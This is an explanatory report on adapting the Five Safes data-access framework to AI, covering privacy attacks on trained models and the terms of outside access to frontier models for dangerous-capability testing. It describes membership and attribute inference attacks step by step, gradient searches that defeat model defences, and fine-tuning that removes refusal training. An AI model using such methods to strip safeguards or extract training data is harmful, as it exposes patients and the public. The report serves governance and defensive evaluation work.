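# Applying the Five Safes framework to AI model access

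## What the Five Safes framework is, and what access to an AI model involves

The Five Safes is a framework for deciding who may use confidential data, and on what terms. Felix Ritchie devised it at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) in the winter of 2002–03, and statistical agencies and data archives in many countries have since adopted it. It divides an access decision into five dimensions: projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Some researchers now apply these dimensions to AI, where companies must decide how far to let outsiders examine the powerful models they have built.

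The Five Safes framework was originally used for decisions about access to data, which are made by the custodian, the body that holds the data. Suppose a statistical office holds survey returns from thousands of firms, which answered on a promise of confidentiality. Economists want the individual returns, called microdata, because published averages hide most of what they need. Publishing the returns would break the promise, but withholding them would mean the public gets much less from a survey it paid for.

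In their 2016 working paper *Five Safes*, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton describe how custodians used to deal with this. Some removed identifying detail before release, some had users sign a confidentiality agreement, and some made researchers travel to a secure facility. These practices rest on incompatible views of researchers, since a confidentiality agreement relies on them to protect the data and anonymisation assumes that they cannot be trusted to do so. Discussions within the custodian's organisation were also difficult. In *The ‘Five Safes’*, Ritchie observes that each profession steers the discussion towards its own subject, so statisticians talk about data protection while IT staff want to specify the computer system first. He wanted a way to take the issues one at a time.

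### The five questions

The ONS still runs its Secure Research Service on the framework. The service is a trusted research environment, meaning a secure computing facility in which approved researchers analyse confidential data that they cannot take away, and the ONS counted 868 current projects there in July 2026. Here are the five questions, each with a control that a facility of this kind might apply:

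- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data? The applicant writes a proposal that explains the public benefit, and a reviewer reads it.
- Safe people: can the custodian trust these users to handle the data properly? Researchers must pass a training course before they get an account.
- Safe settings: how well does the place of work prevent misuse? Researchers can reach the data only from approved rooms or connections.
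- Safe data: how much could the data reveal about an individual? Staff strip out names and addresses before anyone else sees the file.
- Safe outputs: could the published results give somebody away? Staff check each table before it leaves the facility.

Each of these controls comes in degrees. For projects, Desai and colleagues list four levels: no restriction, a record of who the user is, a checklist of legal and ethical requirements, and expert scrutiny. They add that the strictest level is not necessarily the best for society. A slow manual process can keep out good research, and custodians seldom take that loss into account.

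On people, the same paper reports that most breaches by academic users are mistakes. The next largest group of breaches comes from researchers who knowingly break the rules because they find them a nuisance, with no wish to identify anybody. Threats of prosecution are therefore poorly suited to preventing breaches, and as far as the paper's authors knew, no national statistical office had ever brought a criminal case against a researcher. Users worry more about losing access or funding. The paper also warns custodians against treating a professor's title as evidence of care, though this warning is based on the authors' conversations with colleagues.

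Controls on settings can be physical or procedural. The ONS allows accredited researchers to connect from their own organisation's office if the organisation meets its security standards, and from home with further approval. Others book a Safe Room or a SafePod, a secure workspace managed by a separate network. Strict rules about settings sometimes lead to odd workarounds. Desai and colleagues recall a project whose licence required the team to destroy every copy of the data at the end, including backups. The team loaded the file each working day and removed it before the overnight backup ran.

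For data, statisticians can draw on a large technical literature. One common measure is k-anonymity, which requires at least k records to share each combination of identifying characteristics in the file, such as age, sex and district. An intruder who knows those facts about her neighbour then has at best a 1/k chance of picking the right record. A custodian might ask for k = 10 in a public file and k = 3 in a licensed one. The result is partly subjective because it depends on someone's guess about which characteristics an intruder is likely to know.

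Output checking means reviewing results before they leave the secure environment to make sure they reveal nothing confidential. For example, a table of turnover by industry and town may have a cell with only one firm in it, which reveals that firm's turnover. Many other kinds of result carry little risk because of their mathematical form, so checkers can concentrate on tables. Some facilities apply a fixed rule, such as at least ten units in every cell. Desai and colleagues prefer to treat the rule as a starting point that a trained checker may override in either direction, because a fixed rule blocks harmless results and can let harmful ones through.

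### From four safes to five

Ritchie's framework accompanied a proposal to the ONS board at the start of 2003 for a laboratory in which academics could analyse sensitive microdata under supervision. The ONS called it the Virtual Microdata Laboratory (VML). *Secure access to confidential microdata* (Ritchie, 2008) reports that by 2008 it had grown from almost nothing into a major resource for British academics. The framework at first had four safes and left out "safe data", because everyone in the laboratory worked on highly detailed records and the level of detail was hardly a decision. A US data enclave adopted the four-part version in 2005, which is why American accounts often leave data out. By 2008 the ONS had added "safe data" so that the framework could describe everything it released, including open data. The framework was called the "VML security model" until about 2012, when, according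 to Ritchie and Green's *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management*, Statistics New Zealand suggested a more general name. Desai and colleagues instead say that the phrase turned up in a 2013 search on Google's New Zealand site, and they credit an unknown New Zealander. The UK Parliament built the structure into the Digital Economy Act 2017, and Australia later passed a data-sharing law on similar lines.

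### Scales, not pass marks

The framework's designers meant each dimension as a scale, on which the custodian chooses a level of control from none to very high. The word "safe" has misled people, and in the early 2010s organisations began to read the framework as an exam in five parts, all of which a plan had to pass. HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, a guide from the national institute for health data research, describes the controls as adjustable for this reason. Desai and colleagues borrow the image of a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a stereo. They also compare the custodian's options to a Michelin-starred restaurant and a kebab van, either of which can be the right choice depending on the customer's budget and the time of night.

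Ritchie and Green illustrate the idea by comparing three ways of releasing the same dataset. Each cell in the table below shows the level of control.

| | Open data | Licensed download | Secure research centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some: a form to fill in online | High: a person reviews the application |
| People | None | Some: the user accepts a licence | High: compulsory training |
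| Settings | None | Some: advice on a web page | High: a computing environment cut off from outside |
| Outputs | None | None | High: staff review everything that leaves |
| Data | Very high: complete anonymisation | High: for example, very little geography | Minimal: removal of names and other direct identifiers |

Each column is a control profile, the set of levels that one access arrangement applies across the five dimensions. With open data, the custodian does not know who downloads the file or what they do with it, so anonymisation has to provide all the protection. In the secure centre, the custodian knows the users, has approved their purpose, watches the environment and reads the results, so it can show them records in fine detail. The licensed download is in between, because the custodian has some confidence in people who signed a licence but expects a few of them to be careless,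 and it blurs the data accordingly. The overall result is called *safe use*. The guide *Using the Five Safes* explains that it comes from the combination of controls, so the data in a secure centre can be very "unsafe" taken alone.

The table should include an entry even where the custodian applies no control. Ritchie distinguishes between a custodian who says a control is irrelevant and one who admits that it matters but that she cannot apply it. The admission lets outsiders see which risk she has accepted. For open data, the honest entry under "projects" is that anyone may use the file for any purpose, including a malicious one.

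Some users of the framework set hard limits. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, discuss a group led by Boniface that looks for "red lines", combinations that no custodian should permit, such as releasing a file without restriction and without full anonymisation. The group would also reject any project with no ethical basis, however good the computer system. That seems right, and it means the five dimensions cannot be adjusted entirely freely.

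The literature calls the five dimensions independent in two different senses. Desai and colleagues mean that the custodian should discuss each question separately. For example, a committee deciding whether epidemiologists may use a dataset should assume that a suitable facility exists, and leave the facility to whoever designs it, because the ethics of the study do not depend on which computer is used. Afterwards, somebody has to compare the five answers and check that the assumptions hold.

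The effects of the controls are another matter. A simple trade-off between people and settings would look like this, where f is some function that combines the two:

safe use = f(people, setting)

Green and Ritchie reject it in favour of:

safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

The vertical bar means "given". How often a researcher makes mistakes depends partly on the system she is using, and how well the system protects the data depends partly on her training. A custodian therefore cannot score people and settings separately and add the scores together. There is also no measure of how safe a project is, let alone one that uses the same scale as the security of a computing system.

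Green and Ritchie count the lack of numbers as a strength because they think a spurious figure stops people from weighing the evidence. They have a point, but without numbers, two competent custodians can disagree about whether the same control profile is good enough, and the framework gives them no way to settle it. The framework also does not guarantee that anyone sets the controls sensibly, and much of its critics' case rests on this weakness.

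### Data as the residual

The framework's five dimensions have no official order, but its designers recommend leaving data until last. They decide how detailed the data should be once they know who needs it, for what purpose and in what setting. Data is then the *residual*, the dimension adjusted to address whatever risk the other controls leave.

Data controls come last because they can make some studies impossible. Training, reviews and secure rooms add expense and inconvenience, but the researcher can still carry out her study. If the custodian has deleted the district and rounded the income, some studies can't be done, whatever effort she is willing to make. Desai and colleagues conclude that a custodian should alter the data only as much as necessary. Ritchie goes further and leaves outputs until the end as well. He groups projects, people and settings as "managerial" controls and data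 and outputs as "statistical" ones, and would have the custodian work out the managerial controls first.

Costs complicate the advice. Anonymising a public file is expensive at first, but each extra user then costs almost nothing. A secure centre has to pay staff to approve, train and check every user for as long as it stays open. A small custodian with many users who have modest needs may therefore reasonably concentrate on anonymising the data. Sometimes whoever collected the data fixed the level of detail before anyone thought about access, so the other four dimensions have to be adjusted instead. Green and Ritchie allow for this and call the residual approach a suggestion, not a rule. The Digital Economy Act in effect follows the approach, though, by providing for the accreditation of projects, people, settings and outputs and leaving the data to be adjusted to fit them.

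### Two flows of information

Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, add something that the list of five lacks, a sense of sequence. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory on which privacy survives when information moves in keeping with the norms of its setting. Seen this way, a custodian's work involves two movements:

- Type I: data → people
- Type II: outputs → general public

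In the Type I flow, the custodian gives a limited group of researchers access to detailed data. In the Type II flow, the findings go out to everyone. The people dimension describes who receives data in the Type I flow, the data dimension describes what they receive, and the outputs dimension describes the findings that go out in the Type II flow. The projects and settings dimensions are conditions on how information moves, covering what it is for and the environment it passes through.

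An access arrangement may include one flow or both. Open data has only the Type II flow, because the custodian publishes directly to the public, so Bailie and Gong mark people as "not applicable". With a registered download, the custodian vets users and limits the detail in the data, but cannot track the file afterwards, and users can publish what they like. A secure centre controls both flows, as does a less familiar arrangement that the US Census Bureau has used for an income survey. Researchers wrote their analysis code using synthetic records that statistically resembled the real ones. The Bureau then ran the code on the confidential records and reviewed the results before releasing them. The Bureau's control was strict over outputs but only moderate over people.

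The two accounts of the framework classify the controls on open data differently. For the same anonymised file, Green and Ritchie enter very high control under data and none under outputs, while Bailie and Gong enter low control under data and very high control under outputs. This is because Bailie and Gong treat the published file as an output and use "data" to mean the confidential records behind it. The risk is the same either way, but anyone comparing two published control profiles has to check which convention each writer followed.

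Thinking in flows also shows some gaps in the framework. A Five Safes assessment does not record who sends the outputs. The sender may be the custodian, the researcher, or both after negotiation, as in a secure centre where a researcher has a limited "budget" of results to release. The recipient can also vary. A registered user might show her findings to only one business group. Bailie and Gong also point out that the custodian assesses itself. The framework takes the custodian's identity and legitimacy as given and has no dimension for either.

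### What access to an AI model involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The developer is the company that trained the model, and it holds the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a large language model has billions of them. When a user sends a question, the software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Access to a model means how much of this process an outsider can see and change.

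Many researchers and organisations outside an AI developer want access to its models. Government institutes and specialist organisations test whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network. University researchers look for bias or study how the models work inside. In this report, an evaluator is any person or organisation outside the developer that tests the model. Developers run their own tests, but they have a financial interest in the results, and an outside evaluator may try something that the staff did not think of.

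Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, much as an ordinary customer does. It is enough to run a standard exam, count how often the model refuses a harmful request, or search for wordings that get round refusals. But if the model fails to explain how to make a toxin, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. The commercial product may also include filters outside the model, so the failure could come from a filter. Rare behaviour is also hard to catch. If a model gives a certain reply once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

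Grey-box access lets a researcher see some of the model's internals or change some of its settings. The developer might reveal the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. She can then calculate how likely an exact reply that worries her is, without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probability of each of its tokens given the text before it. Or the developer might let her fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her own examples, through an interface that keeps the weights hidden. If a few hundred examples bring out a skill that the model had seemed to lack, the model probably already had it. The term is loosely defined, and two arrangements that both count as grey-box can support quite different tests.

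With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and modify the model's weights. She can record the intermediate numbers inside the model and look for signs of information that never reaches the answer. She can compute gradients, which show how a small change in any number would alter the output, and use them to find inputs that defeat the model's defences far more efficiently than by trial and error. She can also retrain the model however she likes. This work takes skill and a great deal of computing power. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let her run her code there, so she does not necessarily need a copy of the model.

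Developers' strongest reasons for restricting access concern the weights. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Most of the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help can also be lost. Filters and monitoring usually run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in the copy, and further training can undo the model's refusal training. Developers also have a commercial motive, because the weights hold the value of a very expensive training run. More limited forms of access carry smaller versions of the same risks. Competitors can train imitations on a model's outputs, and criminals could use any method an evaluator finds for getting around the safeguards.

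*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers how outside researchers could study models that developers don't fully release. Developers have restricted access to most recent frontier models, which slows the spread of capabilities that can be used for harm as well as good, but also makes independent research harder. Under structured access, the remedy the paper considers, outsiders use the model through a controlled interface, without receiving the weights, and get only the minimum access their work requires. To identify that minimum, the researchers drew up a taxonomy of system access, examined which kinds earlier studies had used most, and interviewed AI researchers about their priorities. They found that lack of access often limited research and that the access people needed varied greatly between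 research areas. They recommend a "research API", an interface that developers would design for outside researchers and evaluators. It would have to offer more than one level of access, because someone measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests may need only its text output, while someone studying its internal representations needs access to those representations.

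## Trained models as research outputs: how the framework has been used for AI

Most published work applying the Five Safes to AI concerns models trained inside a trusted research environment. For example, a researcher with permission to analyse hospital records there might use them to train a machine-learning model that predicts which patients will survive an admission, then ask to take the model out so that hospitals can use it. Under the framework, the model is an output, like a table or a graph, so staff have to check it before it leaves the environment.

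DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) reports interviews with 14 British and 6 foreign environments, none of which had a mature process for checking models. Some environments did not allow machine learning at all because they were unsure how to handle it, according to GRAIMATTER's public summary (2022) of the same recommendations. GRAIMATTER was an eight-month project, with Felix Ritchie on the team, to work out what the checks should be. It was part of DARE UK, a programme for building national infrastructure for research data.

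### Why a model can give away its training data

Output checkers have long treated regression models as harmless. A regression, the standard statistical method for relating an outcome to several factors, reduces thousands of records to a few coefficients, and in practice nobody can work back from those to a patient. The parameters of a machine-learning model also summarise many records at once, but Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* why these models need more care. One reason is that the model can be a file of several million numbers, which a person cannot read through as they would a regression table.

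Some models also contain their training data. A k-nearest-neighbours model predicts a new patient's outcome by finding the k most similar patients in its training records, so the model file must include those records. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, keeps the records closest to the boundary. Anyone who opens the file can read them. Ritchie and colleagues say that researchers do not realise such a file cannot be released, and that output checkers cannot always tell the patient data from the parameters.

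Other models leak information less directly, through overfitting. A model overfits when it has so many adjustable numbers that it picks up the quirks of its training records along with the general pattern. Its predictions are then more confident for patients in the training data than for other patients, so an outsider who can query the model may be able to work out whose records were used. Patients with unusual characteristics are the most exposed, because the model has to adjust most to fit their records.

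A dishonest researcher could also hide data in a model. Hiding data in ordinary statistics is hardly worthwhile, because a table has little room for hidden records and simple checks would usually expose them. But a model file can hold an entire medical scan, and Ritchie and colleagues found no clear way for a manager to check for one.

Just learning that someone was in a model's training data can harm them. Suppose researchers train a model only on people with cancer, to predict how well treatment will work. Proving that a politician was in the training data then proves that he had cancer. In another of DARE UK's examples, an employment agency misuses a model that researchers built to help drug users at risk of insolvency. The agency learns that a job candidate was in the training data, concludes that she uses drugs, and doesn't interview her. These examples are hypothetical. The GRAIMATTER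 team searched the literature for a real data breach through a trained model and found none, which it attributed to how new the practice was in health research.

### A membership inference attack, step by step

A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The staff of an environment can run one themselves before they release a model, with the advantage that they know the right answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model predicts whether patients will survive for five years, and that the researcher trained it on 1,000 patients. The staff held back another 1,000 patients from the same hospital, whom she never saw. They proceed as follows:

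1. They run all 2,000 records through the model and note the probability it gives to what actually happened to each patient.
2. They choose a threshold, such as 0.90, and flag every patient above it as a likely member of the training data.
3. They count the flags in each group. The share of members that they flagged is the true-positive rate, and the share of non-members that they flagged is the false-positive rate.
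4. They compare the two rates. If the model treats both groups alike, the rates will be about equal.

| Threshold | Members flagged, out of 1,000 | Non-members flagged, out of 1,000 | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 300 | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 20 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |

At the 0.90 threshold, three flags in four are correct. But the test uses equal numbers of members and non-members, and members may be a much smaller share of the people a real attacker screens. An attacker who screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the data, will flag about 300 members and 9,900 non-members, so fewer than 3% of the flags will be correct.

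At the 0.99 threshold, 20 of the 21 flags are correct, although the attack misses 98% of the members and its overall accuracy is 51%, barely better than chance. If an attacker already believes there is a 50% chance that a neighbour was in the data, a flag at this threshold raises the probability to about 95%. An average over all the patients would hide the 20 people who are badly exposed, which is why specialists look at the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is very low.

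An outside attacker doesn't have the list of members. He can make up for this by training models of his own on similar data, some with his target's record and some without it. The likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, then calculates:

Λ = p(c | record in the training data) / p(c | record not in the training data)

Here c is the released model's confidence on the target's record, and a large Λ suggests that the record was in the training data. The ratio accounts for some patients being easy to predict. High confidence that a healthy 20-year-old will survive is little evidence that her record was used, since models trained without it would predict her survival with the same confidence.

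Attribute inference goes further and infers missing information in a person's record. In an example from DARE UK, a hacker knows from public sources that a Member of Parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. He queries a hospital's model repeatedly with different values for the characteristics he doesn't know, and infers that the MP is probably overweight with slightly high blood pressure.

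### What GRAIMATTER recommended

The team assumed that environments already applied the Five Safes and proposed additions. Its thirteen main recommendations follow the stages of a project. Sorted by dimension instead, they come to roughly this:

| Dimension | Additions for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Projects | The application explains the disclosure risk and how long people will use the model; members of the public take part in the review |
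| People | Researchers, staff and ethics committees take courses on the risks; researchers sign extra undertakings |
| Settings | The environment provides machine-learning software; a secure web service may host the finished model |
| Data | Staff hold some records back from the researcher for use in simulated attacks |
| Outputs | Staff inspect the training code, the file type and the file size, and run simulated attacks |

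Most of the new work falls under safe outputs. Even a model's file size is informative, because a model much smaller than its training data cannot contain all of it. After release, the model is listed in a public register, and the licence forbids users from attacking the model or using it for other purposes.

The main choice is whether to release the model. Under "model disclosure controls", the researcher can take the file away once staff are satisfied that the model is anonymous. Under "model query controls", the model may still contain personal data, but users can only query it through a server that limits who can send queries and how often. This is close to the structured access that researchers have proposed for frontier models. Query controls prevent white-box attacks, and the researcher may be able to keep a more accurate model because the model itself needs less protection. The team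 favoured neither approach in general, but warned that limits built into software on the customer's premises are much easier to hack than a secure web service.

For k-nearest-neighbours models, support vector machines and other types that store records, and for large neural networks that may memorise them, GRAIMATTER recommends training on aggregated data or using differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that no one person's record can change the result by much. In formal terms, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record, M the training procedure, and R any set of possible models. The procedure is differentially private if:

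P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including somebody's record makes any given result at most about 11% more likely. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but the noise that provides it makes the model less accurate. According to DARE UK's green paper, the noise needed for acceptable privacy usually reduces accuracy too much. The paper's advice on the riskiest models is therefore hard to follow, and a query service may be the only practical way to share some of them.

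To test the risks, the team trained decision trees, support vector machines, neural networks and other models on medical images, health records and administrative data, varied the training settings, and attacked the resulting models. The experiments identified settings to avoid and gave promising signs that software could predict which models would be vulnerable. GRAIMATTER found no single safe threshold, because the threshold depends on the dataset and the type of model. It also found that staff need several tests, and an expert to interpret them, to judge a single model.

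Experts need some idea of how much risk is acceptable, but Ritchie and colleagues report that computer scientists and statisticians disagree about this. Computer scientists count how often an attack succeeds, while statisticians worry about anyone believing they have identified a patient, even wrongly, because a false identification can also destroy public trust.

### The SACRO tools and later guidance

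A follow-up project called SACRO ("semi-automated checking of research outputs") built software to reduce the workload. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for ordinary statistics. A researcher puts "acro" in front of her usual command for making a table, and the software marks the result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. A human checker still makes the decision. The software does not yet catch disclosure by differencing, in which two harmless tables reveal a person when somebody subtracts one from the other. Organisations deploying it include Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales.

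A companion package, SACRO-ML, deals with trained models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes its checks before and after training. Before training, the package warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into ever smaller groups, and the usual software allows a group of one by default. The environment can set a higher minimum in a file that researchers cannot edit. The package also detects whether a researcher has changed the settings after training without retraining the model.

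After training, SACRO-ML runs LiRA and a harsher "worst-case" attack. The worst-case attack learns from the model's outputs on the real training records and on records held back, correctly labelled, which is more help than an outsider is likely to have. For attribute inference, the software calculates a ratio for each attribute:

attribute risk ratio = share of training records at risk / share of other records at risk

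If the attack correctly fills in blood pressure for 12% of the training patients and 8% of other patients, the ratio is 1.5. Only a ratio above 1 counts as a leak, because any useful medical model lets people make some predictions about patients outside its training data. Smith and colleagues describe the software but report no results from it, so readers can't tell from their paper how many real models would fail.

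Later guidance turns these pieces into a procedure. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues) sets out 28 statements covering a project from design to release, each assigned to a role and marked as something that person must, should or could do. Projects are placed in tiers according to how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be. In the scheme from a related poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), staff first sort models into a few groups by the kind of output they produce. If a model stores records, the options are to anonymise the data before training or keep the model behind a query service for trusted users. For other groups, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

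Language models fit poorly into this work. GRAIMATTER excluded models trained elsewhere and then adapted inside the environment, which is how most researchers would use a language model. Ritchie and colleagues set large language models aside as less suitable for development in these environments. This work therefore offers limited help to a researcher who fine-tunes a language model on doctors' notes, despite the obvious risk that the model will memorise text from them. It also does not seem to cover AI agents that carry out analyses inside an environment.

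### How much a passed test proves

These tests are beginning to matter legally. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation that cover AI models. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that the draft calls for testing but doesn't explain how to design a test or how much its result proves. The draft also requires the risk of re-identification to be insignificant for every individual, but tests that average over many records provide little information about any single record.

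A failed attack may mean that the model is safe or that the attack is weak. Brännvall and colleagues want to treat each test as a measuring instrument with a known detection limit. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the model leaks nothing, the test will still flag one of 1,000 training records on average, and by my arithmetic it will flag three or more about 8% of the time. It could therefore easily miss a leak that affects two or three people. One way to find the detection limit is to plant known records in the training data and see whether the test detects them.

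According to Brännvall and colleagues, a successful attack shows only the minimum leakage, and only a formal guarantee such as differential privacy sets a maximum. Their reasoning suggests that Smith and colleagues claim too much when they call their worst-case attack an upper bound on the risk, because someone may later invent a better attack. For large models, a strict guarantee often makes the predictions too imprecise, so custodians have to rely on tests or indirect evidence. Findata, the Finnish authority for the reuse of health data, has applicants fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model, and one of its many questions covers attack testing.

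The uncertainty matters most once the model's weights are released. If someone publishes a stronger attack two years later, the custodian cannot recall the file, and a custodian who has deleted the original records cannot repeat the test. The operator of a query service can tighten its limits or withdraw the model, but this protection is also incomplete. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts and keep any answers already received, and some attacks work even when the service returns only a label such as "high risk".

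### From patient records to dangerous capabilities

In January 2023, a US task force published its final report on plans for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The task force recommended the Five Safes as one of the resource's safeguards. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot a year later, with a separate secure branch for work on sensitive data. Here the framework governs researchers' use of shared facilities, which is a different problem from outside testing of a company's model.

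The 2026 proposal *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would keep the most hazardous biological data in trusted research environments, which are typically organised under the Five Safes, and let developers train AI models there. The raw weights of any model trained on high-hazard data could not leave the environment. The danger is that someone could use the model to harm people, including people who do not appear in its training data. The proposal cites health research platforms as evidence that such environments can serve many users, but acknowledges that those platforms have not hosted large AI training runs.

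The existing work covers researchers who train models on somebody else's confidential data, and the pathogen proposal extends this to hazardous data. No published proposal appears to apply all five dimensions to outside access to a frontier model.

Much of the practical advice would still be useful to a frontier developer, which also cannot recall weights after handing them over and so has to test the model first. A failed attempt to extract something dangerous is weak evidence that a model is safe unless the testers know what their method could have found. Brännvall and colleagues also want the tester to be independent of whoever decides on release, because a provider who picks its own tests has a conflict of interest.

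Frontier developers are mainly trying to prevent a different harm, though. A research environment protects the people in the records, so a model is dangerous there only if it reveals information about them. A frontier developer mainly guards the model itself and its capabilities. Differential privacy does little to help with this because it limits the influence of any one person's record. A model could meet the strictest privacy standard and still explain how to grow a virus, since that knowledge comes from many sources. Testing is also harder, because membership tests can be checked against the known training records, while nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model can do. The model's place in the framework changes as well. For the hospital researcher, the model is an output. For an outside evaluator, it takes the place of the sensitive data, and her findings are the outputs.

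## The five questions applied to a pre-release evaluation of a frontier model

In this invented case, a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it in six weeks. Before then, an outside team has four weeks to test whether the model gives dangerous help in biology, for example by talking an untrained person through growing a virus. The team has two virologists, a biosecurity specialist, two software engineers and a statistician. The developer is the custodian because it holds the model and decides who may use it. It wants to use the Five Safes to set the terms of the team's access.

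Four weeks would be long by recent standards. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, had access to early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for six working days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no developer that appeared to have given more than 20. But xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, that its longest outside test of Grok 4 had run for more than five weeks.

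Controls on a pre-release evaluation have to protect several parties, and a control that helps one can harm another. The public needs protection from a model that could help somebody make a weapon, the developer wants to keep its weights and methods secret, and the evaluation team wants to keep its test questions from the developer.

### Projects

The team applies to test "whether the model gives dangerous help in biology". This purpose is proper but too vague to approve, because a biology exam would not settle it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat every human expert score on its tests of biological knowledge, while the results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio has moved from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it makes people more capable of causing harm.

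Evaluators call this second quantity uplift:

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial of this kind by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute found no such trial at the six other developers it examined.

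Groups that small can answer only a rough question. Suppose that plans score from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the developer would delay its release if the uplift reached 15. With n people in each group, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin ≈ 2 × 20 × √(2/n)

With nine people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points, so even if the team measured no uplift, it could not rule out an uplift of 15 points. With 20 people in each group, the margin falls to about 13 points, which is just enough to rule that out. The developer should check this before it approves the project, because a trial that is too small exposes people to hazardous material without settling the question.

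The main control is an agreed scope. In this case, the two sides agree that the team may test knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, but may not order materials or do laboratory work. They also agree which release decision the result will inform. Nobody can list in advance what a new model can do, so the scope has to leave room for surprises, for example by fixing the model and the subject and letting the team choose its own tests within them. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

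The project fails if it has a hidden purpose, such as collecting recipes or copying the model. It also fails if nobody can use the result, because the scope left out the worrying topic or the report arrived after the release. Even a well-run test supports only a limited claim. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from the results about settings that weren't tested.

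### People

The team needs its two virologists because judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work requires knowing how to grow one. They are also the members best able to act on a dangerous answer, but they probably learn the least from the model because they already know most of what it could tell them. The engineers know less biology and could learn more from it, so a developer that vets only the scientists may be focusing on the wrong people.

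The volunteers in the uplift trial are harder to vet. The trial needs people without special training, so the developer cannot ask for credentials. Twenty of them will spend two days with a model that answers anything. Anthropic contracted its participants through two companies, SepalAI and Mercor. Economists who use the ONS's records don't usually recruit members of the public and give them access to the data. The team could check the volunteers' identities and backgrounds, supervise the sessions and prevent anyone from keeping a copy of the answers.

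Most existing controls on evaluators are contractual. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements. Under the EU code, evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security protocols. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing further measures from other industries, including staff screening, accounts that expire automatically, and limiting each person to the information their role requires.

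People who test frontier models do not seem to have an equivalent of the ONS's compulsory training course. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The developer in the example therefore has to rely heavily on the reputation of the team and the institution behind it, although a well-known laboratory's name is weak evidence that the team will be careful.

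The most practical sanction is loss of access, which data researchers already fear more than prosecution. It may deter an evaluation organisation even more, because testing unreleased models can be a large part of its work. But it could also lead the team to soften an unwelcome finding to keep the developer's goodwill, which is one form of the conflict of interest created when a developer chooses its examiners. The contract should therefore list the breaches that end access, and a critical report should not be among them. Payment raises a similar concern. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results.

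As with data, most failures will probably come from carelessness. An engineer might paste a transcript into an unapproved program or leave it on a laptop. Deliberate misuse is less likely but could be much worse. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack. Vetting can also be too strict. If the developer turns away everyone who knows how to grow a virus, the remaining team may not recognise a dangerous answer.

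### Settings

The team can do most of its work through an interface on the developer's servers, sending questions and receiving answers over an encrypted connection while the weights stay on those servers. If the engineers also need to look inside the model, they can visit the developer's offices, or the developer can run their code on servers with no outside connection. Charnock and colleagues list controls for such visits that other industries already use, including supervised reading rooms, escorts, and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. When a model can run programs and use the internet, the setting has to contain the model as well as the people testing it.

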